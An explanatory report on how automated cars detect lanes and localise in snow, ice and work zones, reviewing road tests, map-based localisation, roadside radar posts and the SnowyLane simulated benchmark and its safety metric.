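# Self-driving cars in snow, on ice and on roads whose lane markings change

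## How an automated car finds its lane and judges its grip

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. They range from family cars that keep themselves in the middle of a motorway lane while a driver watches the road to taxis in several American cities that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds work best on dry, clearly painted roads. Snow hides the lane markings, changes the shape of the roadside, sticks to the sensors and reduces the tyres' grip. It also changes where human drivers go, since they cannot see the lines either.

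### One car on a dry road

A driverless taxi carries three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can pick up a red light or the words on a sign, but they depend on light from the scene and give distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of measured points that is accurate to centimetres and as good at night as by day. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed in almost any weather, though it usually shows shapes coarsely. The current system of Waymo (2024), an American operator of driverless taxis, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view.

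Lane detection software finds lane boundaries in camera or lidar data. Lane paint contrasts with asphalt in camera images and reflects more laser light back to the lidar than asphalt does. *LiDAR-based HD Map Localization using Semantic Generalized ICP with Road Marking Detection* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps only the highly reflective points, merges several lidar scans into a denser overhead image of the road, and passes it to a neural network that labels the markings.

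The labelled markings also help with map-based localisation, which means finding the car's position by matching what its sensors detect to a detailed stored map. Satellite positioning often supplies a first guess. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how the software then searches nearby for the position where the sensor data and map agree best, either by looking for a few landmarks or by matching the whole point cloud. Landmarks take less computing, but there must be enough of them. A long painted line fixes how far left or right the car is but gives almost no information about how far along the road it is, so Gong and colleagues' matching algorithm discounts the direction in which the line runs.

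Once the car's sensor data matches the map well, its software can get the lane's position from the map, even where no sensor can detect the lane. Most of the differences between kinds of automated car in snow come from whether they can do this.

Meanwhile, other software tracks the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, puts steering corrections and emergency braking on a scale of milliseconds, and choices such as whether to overtake or use a gap in traffic on a scale of seconds.

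The planner also needs an estimate of the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest grip force between tyre and road divided by the weight on the tyre. It limits braking, accelerating and cornering, and halving it doubles the shortest possible braking distance. On dry asphalt, assuming a high value is seldom wrong.

### Paint for ordinary cars, maps for driverless ones

The lane-keeping feature in a privately owned car does much less than this. Rajesh Rajamani is a mechanical engineer at the University of Minnesota who works on winter driving. He says in *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads* that every lane-keeping system on the market uses cameras to measure the car's distance from the lane markings. The steering controller continuously corrects that distance, so it cannot work without the measurement. Some products add a second source of information. General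 Motors' Super Cruise combines a stored map with precise satellite positioning, but works only on freeways that the company has mapped. Nissan's ProPilot centres the car at low speed only while tracking another car ahead.

The cost of detailed maps explains much of the reliance on painted lane markings. Making a map starts with a three-dimensional scan of the road. Engineers then label the signs, signals and buildings, and the map has to be kept current. Rajamani points out that companies therefore tend to map a city centre or a fixed route. This works for a taxi fleet that stays in one city but is poorly suited to cars sold across a whole country. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that Waymo sends out cars with human drivers to map each new city before it opens a service there.

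Engineers disagree about whether maps help or hinder self-driving cars in winter. Ben Bauchwitz of the research company Charles River Analytics told Smart Cities Dive that if a car has several types of sensor, at least one will usually work in any weather. Eran Ofir, who runs the mapless-driving company Imagry, replied that storms can disrupt cars that rely on maps, and that comparing several streams of data slows a car's reactions. He thought Tesla, whose Autopilot has used only cameras since 2023, was better placed because its software takes cues from all the objects around the car. Ofir has a commercial interest in mapless driving, but some evidence supports his worry about maps. However, a camera-only car has no other type of sensor to fall back on when snow degrades its cameras.

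### The same road under snow

Falling snow first interferes with the car's sensors, some more than others. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a test of AI models on driving scenes in bad weather, reports from earlier work that camera images lose contrast and gain noise, lidar point clouds become sparse and unstable because particles scatter the beam, and radar holds up better but gives only coarse geometry. Some laser pulses bounce straight back off the flakes. The main argument for carrying all three sensors is that they do not fail together, but radar, the most robust of them, is little help in finding a painted line.

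Snow, ice and slush also stick to the sensor housings, which Waymo (2022) compares to a dirty windscreen. This is probably the easiest winter problem to solve, because engineers can address it with hardware. Waymo's current cars have an automatic cleaning system with heating elements. Waymo (2026) adds that lidar and radar compensate when a camera's view is limited, but gives no figures for how much the car can still perceive.

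Rajamani's team found with its test vehicle that snow stays on the lane markings after it has gone from the middle of the lane, where passing tyres melt it first. A road can therefore look largely clear while the markings a lane-keeping camera needs are still covered, and in that state the system will not engage.

Snow can also look like a lane marking. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 paper, compares lidar images of a highway exit and a roundabout taken in October and January. Paint and snow both appear bright in the images. At the exit, snow along the road edge had covered the left-hand markings, leaving a bright border roughly where the bright line had been. Software that looks for a long pale stripe beside dark asphalt may well mistake the edge of the snow for the edge of the lane, but road tests would be needed to show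 how often this happens. The researchers could still estimate the width of the road from the snowbanks on either side.

A car can use a stored map to find its lane when the paint is hidden, if enough of the surroundings still match the map. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes an automated shuttle that can find its position from mapped lamp posts, building walls and kerbs when satellite positioning drops out and snow covers the road. Snow hardly alters poles and walls, which makes them good landmarks, but it does change the ground. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, concludes that lying snow disturbs localisation much more than falling snow does.

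*Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a collection of driving data from difficult roads, reports that snowbanks made it harder to match lidar scans accurately to a map from a clear day, because the banks appeared as ground at the wrong height. The errors were worst in height, roll and pitch (the car's tilt sideways and front to back), which matter less for lane-keeping than sideways position does. Accuracy recovered fully when the map and scan both came from snowbank days. One remedy is therefore a map for each season, although snowbanks grow and shrink all winter. According to the 2021 survey, the company Sensible4 instead builds one less detailed map from a year of lidar data, keeping the features common to all seasons.

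Snow and ice also reduce grip, which is harder to measure than a lane line is to find. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction, but the article gives no error rates. Frances Zhu, who researches autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told the Denver newspaper Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". The tyres give no early warning, because their limit of grip can be detected only under load, when the car is already braking or turning.

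Drivers who cannot see the lane lines under snow follow the tyre tracks of earlier vehicles. Rajamani calls the resulting paths "pseudo-lanes", referred to here as improvised lanes, and they may not match the marked lanes. Zhu told Westword that when snow covers the markings, an automated car has to rely on its map and on the vehicles around it. These agree on a dry road, but in snow the map may place the lane a metre to the left of where everyone is driving. A car with flawless localisation would then be in the correct position, but not where nearby drivers expect it.

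Connected vehicles, which exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a central server, might use that data to settle such disagreements. Waymo's taxis already do a little of this, sharing the road conditions each car detects with the rest of the fleet in the same city. How far such sharing could go depends on the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on a road that have a given technology. Even a taxi fleet that is well connected internally may make up only a small fraction of the traffic in a snowstorm.

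Several of these problems arise because lane detection and much of the other software consist of models trained on examples, and their accuracy can drop when the road stops resembling those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Snow is a severe case because, as Rajamani notes, the industry did most of its testing in places such as California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. It supplements its limited snow driving with simulation, including of the snowfall that hit New Orleans in early 2025, which the company describes as a once-in-a-century event. An event like that is an edge case, meaning a rare situation or a rare combination of ordinary ones that nobody prepared the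 system for.

### When the weather goes beyond the design

What should happen when the car cannot cope depends on who is driving it. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human driver stays responsible, whereas a driverless service carries passengers with no human driver in the car. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that driver assistance supports the driver but never replaces them, and that it may fail to recognise some environmental conditions. The regulation also warns that drivers are likely to supervise such a system less closely as it improves. In snow, the assistance works through the easy part of the journey and drops out where the markings vanish, leaving a possibly inattentive person to take over on a slippery road.

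Manufacturers state in advance the operational design domain of an automated driving system, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which it is designed to operate. ASAM, a standards body, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions only, which excludes snow. Other cases are less clear, because weather can change in minutes and lane markings can disappear for a hundred metres and then return. SAE International, an engineering society whose vocabulary regulators have largely adopted, describes such a case in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A highway system needs clearly visible lane lines and a human in the driving seat who is ready to take over on request. When the lines disappear briefly, the car continues by using other sensors, a digital map or the vehicle in front. When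 they later disappear for longer, the system asks the human to drive.

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so when it cannot or should not continue a trip, it has to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. EU law calls the move that gets it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. This report uses "safe stop" for both. Depending on what has gone wrong, the car can stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or return to the depot. Operators can also act before any car is in difficulty. In 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause its service if the weather went beyond what its technology could handle.

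Regulators are now writing these ideas into international rules. The March 2026 draft of a UN global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe a system's operational design domain, including road conditions and weather, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June, UN News (2026) reported that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A companion regulation on the approval of such vehicles is still pending. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

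Snow makes a safe stop harder than the definitions suggest. A snowbank may cover the shoulder where a taxi would normally pull over. If the car stops in its lane instead, it blocks the tracks that the vehicles behind it are following, and those vehicles need much longer to brake on the slippery road.

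## Road tests of lane detection in winter

The most direct way to learn how snow affects lane detection is to drive a car with a lane camera through a winter and log what its software detects. A few university and government teams have done this in the northern United States. Their tests of commercial cameras all date from before 2025, and the products have changed since, so the numbers are out of date. The tests still show how little snow it takes to make a lane camera fail, and what the driver sees when it does. The 2025 and 2026 tests described below cover the main alternative, finding the lane from a stored map.

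### Lane cameras on public roads

Researchers from Western Michigan University tested lane detection in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in the winter of 2020–21, using a camera system from an unnamed company that they describe as a leading supplier. Goberville, Kadav and Asher (2022), in *Tire Track Identification*, report that the system found the left and right lane lines in 21.8% of the winter driving. The software also rates its confidence in each detection, and a lane-keeping feature should steer only on the confident ones. The paper's abstract puts these at under 1% of all frames, while the main text gives 0.9% of the 21.8%, or about one frame in 500. On either figure, a driver would have had almost no steering help that winter.

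Snow cover varied during the test, and the 21.8% seems to combine stretches where the lines were buried with stretches where they were partly visible. It therefore depends on how much it snowed in Kalamazoo and how well the city ploughed, as well as on the camera and software. The paper has no comparable figure for the same system on dry roads. The team responded by training software to find tyre tracks instead of lane lines.

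In *Influence of Autonomous and Partially Autonomous Vehicles on Minnesota Roads*, Espindola, Alexander and Rajamani (2023) of the University of Minnesota sorted their tests by how much of the lane paint a person could see. Their research vehicle, MnCAV, is a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with a commercial Mobileye camera that estimates the position of the lane lines and rates each detection from 0 (nothing found) to 3 (excellent). On a dry, straight test track, the rating was 3 most of the time, and the van stayed within about 8 cm of the lane centre once it had settled.

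The team then drove on local freeways in three kinds of snow. Wet snow that melted as it landed made no difference, and the rating stayed at 3 for nearly the whole drive. In heavy snow that hid every line, the rating fell to 0 except at a few bare patches. In moderate snow, a person could still see most of the markings, but the rating jumped almost constantly between 0, 1 and 2. When the van steered itself for a short time in these conditions, it left its lane several times and the safety driver had to take over. The camera detected the lines a good part of the time, but the gaps made the system unusable.

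The camera did not necessarily cause all of those departures. On a dry highway with gentle bends, the van had crossed the inside line even though the camera was tracing the lane correctly, because the steering software that came with the van did not follow the path it was given. On the very tight turns at the ends of the test track, the camera estimated a right-hand bend where the road curved left. The detection ratings are therefore better evidence of the effect of snow than the van's lane departures are.

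The team also drove on Interstate 35W north of Minneapolis about an hour after a heavy snowfall, when the ploughs had been through. The road was largely safe, and a human driver could see the lanes from the wheel tracks, but the camera's rating was still 0 most of the time. Snow had lasted longer on the markings than in the wheel paths, as Rajamani describes, and drivers probably encounter these conditions more often than a blizzard.

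Ploughs travel inside the lane and mainly clear the middle, so Espindola and colleagues recommend that road agencies clear the lane lines too. The University of Minnesota's project summary, *Autonomous vehicles*, adds that agencies may have to reconsider how much snow they accept on less-used roads. Neither document estimates what these changes would cost.

### Two cars on an Ohio test track

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes tests of five production cars with driver assistance, labelled Vehicles A to E. The tests took place on a closed track in East Liberty, Ohio, where the crew could create the weather conditions instead of depending on natural snowfall, as researchers on public roads must.

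In March 2018 the crew froze a sheet of ice about 6 mm thick over the sensors of three cars. None of them could keep its lane with any ice in front of its cameras. Falling snow was much less of a problem, and none of the cars tested in it had difficulty following another vehicle, even when a snow gun briefly hid the car in front.

The tests with snow on the ground took place in January 2019, with Vehicles D and E. A professional driver brought the car to 45 mph (72 km/h), steered it gently towards the left-hand line and let go of the wheel to see whether the car would steer itself back. The crew repeated this with the lines clear, partly covered by natural snow, and completely buried under snow collected from drifts and spread along the paint.

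| Lane lines | Car | Runs | Car detected the lines | Car stayed in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | D | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | E | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Patchy snow | D | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Patchy snow | E | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Buried | D | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Buried | E | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Neumeister and Pape conclude that the cars did better in full snow cover than in patchy cover, but the run counts only partly support this. Vehicle D detected the lines more often when they were buried, and it warned its driver on six of seven runs in full cover, compared with three of nine in patchy cover. However, it left the lane on every run in full cover, while in patchy cover it stayed in the lane on four of nine. Vehicle E did well throughout, and slightly better in patchy cover.

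Oddly, Vehicle D detected snow-covered lines more often than clear ones. Neumeister and Pape think that the paint on this track contrasted weakly with the road surface, and that the edge of the spread snow stood out more sharply. If so, the car was tracking the snow, which worked because the crew had laid it along the lines. On a public road, the edge of the snow is wherever the plough or the wind left it, and a car that follows it could misjudge its position with high confidence. The bright border of snow in the Finnish lidar images poses the same hazard for lidar.

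The cars also differed in how much they needed to detect before they would steer. One required both lane lines, another needed one line and a seam in the road, and a third could track a single line or any edge with enough contrast. The third car will keep working longer as snow builds up, but it is probably also the easiest to mislead. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), a summary of the same tests, mentions a car that could not sense the lane line with even a very small amount of snow on the ground, though it does not give the amount.

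These differences between cars of nearly the same age are the most useful finding from the Ohio tests. A driver who has learned how much snow one car's lane-keeping can handle may be badly wrong about another's. The owners' manuals of the time were little help, since they all warned, in wording that varied by maker, that the systems could not work in every kind of weather.

### Work zones

Road crews also change lane markings, so the paint may be clearly visible but out of date. Espindola and colleagues tested this at the MnROAD track with their minivan, using the same camera and 0-to-3 rating.

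The researchers first set traffic cones along a lane line and drove past at about 5 mph (8 km/h). Cones just behind the line had no effect. Cones on the line had no effect when spaced 10 feet (3 m) apart, but the rating fell to 2 at a spacing of 6 feet and to 0 at 3 feet. Barrels, which are larger, lowered it to 2 even at 10 feet. A row of cones therefore affects a lane camera much as patchy snow does, by covering too much of the line at once.

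Next they divided an unmarked road into two lanes with about 30 temporary raised markers, the small reflective tabs that crews stick to fresh asphalt. The camera detected them for only about a second of the run, and very poorly. In a real work zone, those tabs would be the only lane line drivers had.

The last experiment tested conflicting lines. The team covered a strip of freezer tape in lane paint and laid it at an angle across the road, so that it led into the opposite lane as a diversion would. A person then drove the van along the tape. The camera kept reporting the original lane and never detected the diversion. Under automatic steering, the van would presumably have stayed in the original lane and reached whatever the diversion was meant to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that one short strip of tape is a weak imitation of a repainted road. A longer diversion might have been detected.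 They concluded that the software follows whichever set of lines is clearest and cannot use the surrounding scene to work out which set is current.

They advise drivers to take over the steering in work zones, and road agencies to give drivers enough warning to do so. Based on the cone result, they also suggest placing cones 3 feet apart along the old line, which would hide it from the camera and leave only the new line to follow.

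### Yellow paint and radar posts

Snow makes lanes hard to detect partly because most lane paint is white. Norway paints its centre lines yellow, and Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack tested in *Camera-Based Lane Detection* (2021) whether that makes them easier for a camera to find. They filmed white and yellow lines on a one-tenth scale model road under half a centimetre of artificial snow. They also filmed a yellow line on a snowy airfield before clearing, after ploughing and after brushing, and the E6 highway under up to 2 cm of snow on a dim December afternoon in 2019.

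A colour image can be split into channels, which are layers for properties such as brightness, hue and saturation. For each channel, the researchers added up the pixel values in every column of the image and looked for a spike where the line should be, which is a simple version of what lane detection software does. The yellow line on the airfield, whether ploughed or brushed, did not show up in brightness alone, the greyscale image that most such software uses. It did show up in saturation and in two channels that record colour separately from brightness. On the E6, the white edge line did not show up in any channel, and the yellow centre line showed up only in hue.

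Yellow paint therefore helps, but only if the car has a colour camera and its software uses the right colour channel, which varied between scenes. Some cars have greyscale cameras, which detect yellow less easily than white. Snow can also hide paint of any colour. The airfield line did not show under 2.5 cm of snow, and on the model road half a centimetre hid both colours from a camera at rear-view mirror height.

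Storsæter and colleagues tested images rather than a working lane-keeping system, so their results don't show how many more kilometres a car could keep its lane with yellow lines. They estimate that changing the colour of the centre line on all of Norway's public roads would cost 100 to 200 million US dollars. Finland is phasing out yellow, and a single colour is cheaper to maintain.

Another option is to mark the road with something that stands above the snow. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* mentions poles in Hokkaido, Japan, with arrows that point down at the edge of the road for drivers who cannot see it. *Connected and Automated Driving in Snowy and Icy Conditions* (Kotilainen, Händel and colleagues, 2021) describes poles for cars to find by radar, which engineers tested in Finnish Lapland over two winters from 2017 to 2019. Ordinary lamp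 posts were poor radar targets, so the engineers built their own targets, using a tube that held three 20 cm metal corner reflectors and a plastic cover to keep the snow off.

They put 97 of these poles along a test road in Muonio, mostly 20 m apart, and drove past at 80 km/h. The car's radar detected every one. The reflections were two to three times as strong as those from the snow poles and signs along the road. Blowing snow and higher speed weakened the signal and made the measured positions less accurate. An oncoming car with a trailer hid the left-hand poles for two or three seconds, or about 45 to 65 m of driving at 80 km/h, but the right-hand poles stayed in view. With this spacing, at least two poles on each side would stand between the car and a lorry driving a safe distance ahead.

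The radar performed well, though the experiment tested detection and not steering. The drawback is that a road with a pole every 20 m on both sides needs 100 per kilometre, and someone has to replace those that ploughs knock down. This makes more sense for a few important northern highways than for a whole network. *SnowyLane*, a 2025 project, avoids the expense by training camera software to find the roadside posts that many rural roads already have.

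### Finding the lane from a map

In January 2016 Ford announced that it was testing automated cars on snow-covered roads in Michigan, including at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test town. The cars used map-based localisation to cope with hidden lane lines. They mapped the roads with lidar in good weather, and when snow later covered the lines, they found their position from signs, buildings and other landmarks above the snow.

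The trial was more a demonstration of the method than a measurement of its performance, and it did not solve the problem of how expensive the maps are to make and update. Snow adds to the updating because it changes the surroundings. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) describes a robot vehicle that navigated by matching lidar scans to a stored map. As ploughing built up snowbanks beside the road, the share of each scan that overlapped with the map steadily fell, and on one run the system twice failed to find its starting position.

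*Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) reports that a tracked robot's lidar localisation failed on one run where ploughed snowbanks had reached 3 m. Localisation worked where the lidar could still detect trees and other tall objects. The snowbanks also blocked the route the robot had learned, especially in turns, so it could not have repeated its path even with a perfect position estimate. A car has the same problem when its map shows a lane where there is now a snowbank.

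Streets in a large city are an easier case. For *Boreas Road Trip*, discussed in the previous section, a University of Toronto team drove a suburban loop of about 8 km ten times. They made a map from one drive on a clear day, then tested how accurately software could place the car on it using lidar recordings from the other nine. The average sideways error was 1.4 cm on the four clear days and 2.5 cm on the five days with snowbanks, both far better than lane-keeping requires. Radar averaged 6.6 cm on the same loop. The lidar height error rose from 3 cm on the clear days to almost 19 cm on the days with snowbanks.

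Snowbanks on a suburban street look like a manageable problem for map-based localisation. The software's large errors came from a lack of distinctive surroundings. Lidar localisation was off by 3 m or more on 14 of the 42 drives, and all 14 were in a tunnel, on an elevated highway or on a forest road. The effect of snowbanks was measured separately only in the suburbs, so the experiment does not show what happens on a country road that has few landmarks and loses some of them to snow. The team ran the software on recorded data and did not use it to steer a car.

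Satellite positioning could fill some of these gaps, since it needs no landmarks. The European Space Agency article *Autonomous driving on intelligent road at Europe's edge* describes tests on a specially equipped 10 km stretch of the E8 highway in Finland, where a robotic car could get its position to within 20 cm over two successive seasons. That is accurate enough to stay in a normal lane, but it depended on equipment that other roads lack. Kotilainen and colleagues note that satellite coverage is thinner in the Arctic and that the magnetic storms behind the northern lights disturb the signals.

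In January 2026 a Finnish group tested an automated car in Lapland that found its position from a detailed map alone, without satellites, according to the National Land Survey of Finland's *Autonomous vehicles passed Lapland's winter test*. The agency says all the technologies passed but gives no figures for accuracy or distance. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes another method, a radar that scans the ground beneath the car and matches the pattern to a stored one, at up to highway speed. Snow on the surface should have little effect on this system, but it needs its own map of what lies under the road.

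### How far the results reach

These tests cover a handful of places and about a dozen vehicles, with few runs. Vehicle E kept its lane on all seven runs with clear lines, but a car that failed one run in five would still keep its lane seven times in a row about a fifth of the time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a system is fit for daily use. Large differences, such as a rating that falls from 3 to 0 when the lines disappear, are safe to rely on, but small ones, such as Vehicle E's six runs against seven, are not.

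The missing product names are a bigger problem, because nobody outside the project can buy the successor to the Kalamazoo camera or to Vehicle D, repeat the test and see what has improved. The Minnesota team did name its camera, but fitted it to an experimental van whose steering had faults that a production car would probably not have. Neither the Toronto nor the Lapland test used a commercial lane-keeping system, so neither can update these older results.

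Snow is also hard to standardise. The Minnesota researchers tested in natural snow on different days and graded it by eye. Conditions varied in Kalamazoo as well. The Ohio crew controlled the snow, but it lay in a neat strip of dry powder along each line, unlike snow on a road that has had traffic and salt on it. So far it has been difficult to test in snow that is both realistic and repeatable.

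All of these tests measure accuracy against the painted lane, so a car that scored perfectly in Toronto or Ohio could still be out of line with traffic that had formed improvised lanes.

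## Image benchmarks of lane detection in snow

Natural snow differs from one drive to the next, so when a lane camera fails in a road test, researchers cannot easily tell why. An image benchmark gives them more control. It is a fixed set of road images labeled with the correct answers, so researchers can run any lane detection software on the same images and compare the scores. If the images come from a simulator or an image editor, researchers can also vary the snow while keeping the road the same. However, artificial snow may not affect the software as real snow does.

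### One landscape under three depths of snow

*SnowyLane*, the project on detecting roadside posts, is also the first large lane benchmark with snow lying on the road. A group led from the University of Tübingen presented it in November 2025. They modelled part of rural southern Germany in the driving simulator CARLA and recorded 80,000 camera and lidar frames, 20,000 in summer and 20,000 at each of three snow levels. In light snow the fields and verges are white and the road is wet, but no snow lies on the road itself, according to the dataset's web page, *snowy lane*. In medium snow the tyre tracks are clear and some of the paint at the road's edge is not visible. Heavy snow covers the whole road, including the tyre tracks.

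The group trained three existing camera networks, SCNN, RESA and UFLD, on summer images only and tested them on snow, then trained them on winter images and tested them again. Each result has three scores. 2D accuracy is the share of points along the lane lines that the network places within 5 pixels of the right spot in the image. 3D accuracy is the share it places within 10 cm of the right spot on the ground. The lane safety metric estimates how safe it would be to drive by the detected lane, from 0 (a high risk of death) to 1 (safe). Each table cell gives the results for SCNN, RESA and UFLD, in that order, on roads lined with posts.

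| Trained on | Tested on | 2D accuracy | 3D accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Summer | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Summer | Light snow | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.97 |
| Summer | Heavy snow | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.94 |
| Winter | Light snow | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
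| Winter | Medium snow | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Winter | Heavy snow | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.66 |

In heavy snow, the 2D accuracy of two of the three networks, SCNN and RESA, fell from 0.92 to 0.04. Winter training raised SCNN's accuracy to 0.75, or to 0.85 on roads without posts.

The light-snow result is more surprising. Nothing covers the paint at that level, yet SCNN dropped to 0.56, with a safety score of 0.04. The network had learned to find lane lines on roads through green countryside, and the distribution shift to a white background seems to have been enough to cause the drop. The commercial camera in the Minnesota tests kept its excellent rating in a roughly similar scene, with wet snow melting on the freeway. Its maker had presumably trained it on far more varied roads, so the benchmark probably exaggerates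 how badly a commercial product would do in light snow.

The recovery in heavy snow also needs careful interpretation. Neither asphalt nor paint is visible in those images, so a network that scores 0.75 is inferring the lines from the verges, trees and snowbanks that the simulator places along the road. All the frames also come from a single simulated map, which the network may have partly memorised. In real snow that hid every line, the Minnesota camera's rating fell to 0 except at a few bare patches, which at least signals the steering software to disengage. The benchmark scores only position, so a network can get full marks for a good guess and gets no credit for identifying it as a guess.

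The paper's text doesn't match its results table for light snow. The researchers write that all the summer-trained networks kept a high 2D accuracy and safety score there, while 3D accuracy fell by about 90%. The table gives the summer-trained SCNN a 2D accuracy of 0.56 and a safety score of 0.04, with 3D accuracy down by half. The description fits the winter-trained rows much better, so it may belong to another run. The table also has an error in a row that combines the three snow levels. It lists the summer-trained SCNN's 2D accuracy as 0.04, but if the levels count equally, the 0.56 in light snow alone would put the average above 0.18. The largest gain the researchers report from winter training, 0.83 in 2D accuracy, relies on that row. The gain of 0.71 in heavy snow is safer to quote.

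### How a lane can be inaccurate and still count as safe

After winter training, SCNN has a 3D accuracy of 0.09 in medium snow but a safety score of 1.00. The safety score's tolerances, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) describe in *LSM*, explain most of this discrepancy. The score uses the lower of its two main parts.

One part concerns distance ahead. The car must detect the lane far enough in front to stop if the lane ends, and the required distance is

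d = 1.1 × (v·t + v²/2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the braking deceleration. The factor of 1.1 is a margin for environmental influences. The simulated car drove at only 50 km/h, so the networks detected far enough ahead easily.

The other part measures the sideways distance between the centre of the detected lane and the centre of the true one, and it allows far more than 10 cm of error. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has (3.5 − 1.8)/2 = 0.85 m to spare on each side, and the metric counts the first 80% of that, 0.68 m, as safe. Within that range the score falls from 1.0 to 0.8. A lane whose lines are both detected 30 cm too far to the left therefore fails the 3D test at every point but still scores about 0.91.

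The tolerance does not explain scores of 0.99, because by the same formula those allow a centre error of only about 3 cm. Two other rules help explain these scores. If the network draws both lines 20 cm too far out, the errors cancel and the centre is still correct. The metric also ignores deviations shorter than the distance the car travels during its processing delay.

The low 3D scores remain odd, because the camera's geometry alone does not explain them. The 2D test allows an error of 5 pixels, which covers more ground the further away the point is. For the simulated camera, which has a 110° field of view, 5 pixels is 10 cm at about 13 m and 22 cm at 30 m, so a line can pass the 2D test and fail the 3D one over most of its length. But the geometry was the same in summer, when SCNN and RESA scored above 0.9 on both tests. Winter training also lowered SCNN's 3D accuracy in light snow from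 0.47 to 0.06 while raising its 2D accuracy to 0.92. A fault in converting image positions into road positions would produce this pattern, though so might other things. The 2D scores are the better guide to how these networks respond to snow.

The safety score is also only as accurate as the braking value used to calculate it. A car that needs 12 m to brake from 50 km/h on a dry road needs 48 m if snow cuts its grip to a quarter, far more than a 10% margin allows for. Slowing to 30 km/h would bring the distance back to about 17 m. A score of 1.00 in heavy snow therefore reflects the steering, and it applies to the whole car only if the speed suits the surface.

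### Finding the lane from roadside posts

German rural roads have standard marker posts, called delineators, that are 1 m tall and stand half a metre outside the edge line. Lanes on the benchmark's roads are 3.5 m wide. A car that can find the posts can therefore calculate where the lane markings are. *SnowyLane* does this in four steps.

First, an object detector finds the posts. Lidar measures their position directly, while a camera has to estimate their distance. Next, the software joins consecutive posts on each side with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that four points define:

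B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t·P₁ + 3(1−t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃.

As t runs from 0 to 1, the curve goes from the first post, P₀, to the second, P₃. The control points, P₁ and P₂, generally don't lie on the road's edge. They make the curve follow the road's direction at both posts, and each is about a third of the curve's length from its post. With posts 30 m apart on a straight road, that is 10 m after the first and 10 m before the second. Where a third post is visible, the software places the control points on either side of the middle post as mirror images, which prevents a kink.

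The third step moves each curve half a metre towards the road, at right angles to its direction, so that it lies on the buried edge line. Finally, the software calculates the number of lanes and draws the lines between them. It subtracts the two half-metre offsets from the distance between facing posts and divides the result by the lane width. Posts 8 m apart give (8 − 1)/3.5 = 2 lanes, and posts 11.5 m apart give 3. The count can still be right when the measurement is poor, since posts measured as 9 m apart instead of 8 m give 2.3, which rounds to 2. However, any error in locating a post directly affects the position of the lines.

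After training on summer images, where white posts stand against green fields, two of the camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, found no posts against snow. The lidar detector PV-RCNN, which works from shape, reached a 3D accuracy of 0.74 in heavy snow and a safety score of 0.90 without training on any winter data. It reached only 0.15 on the summer images, which is hard to explain. After winter training, YOLOv5 also reached 0.74 in heavy snow, compared with 0.29 for the best of the lane networks.

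The researchers then added simulated snowfall of 5 to 20 mm an hour to the training and test data, drawing flakes onto the camera images and altering the lidar scans to match. In heavy snow, the score of the lidar detector PV-RCNN fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, but the camera detectors did far worse: Faster R-CNN fell from 0.73 to 0.09 and YOLOv5 from 0.74 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that snowfall had no significant effect, which is fair only for the lidar. The camera detectors' safety scores stayed at 0.90 or more, so the drop again shows up only in the stricter score. The lidar result also depends on how closely the simulated flakes match real ones.

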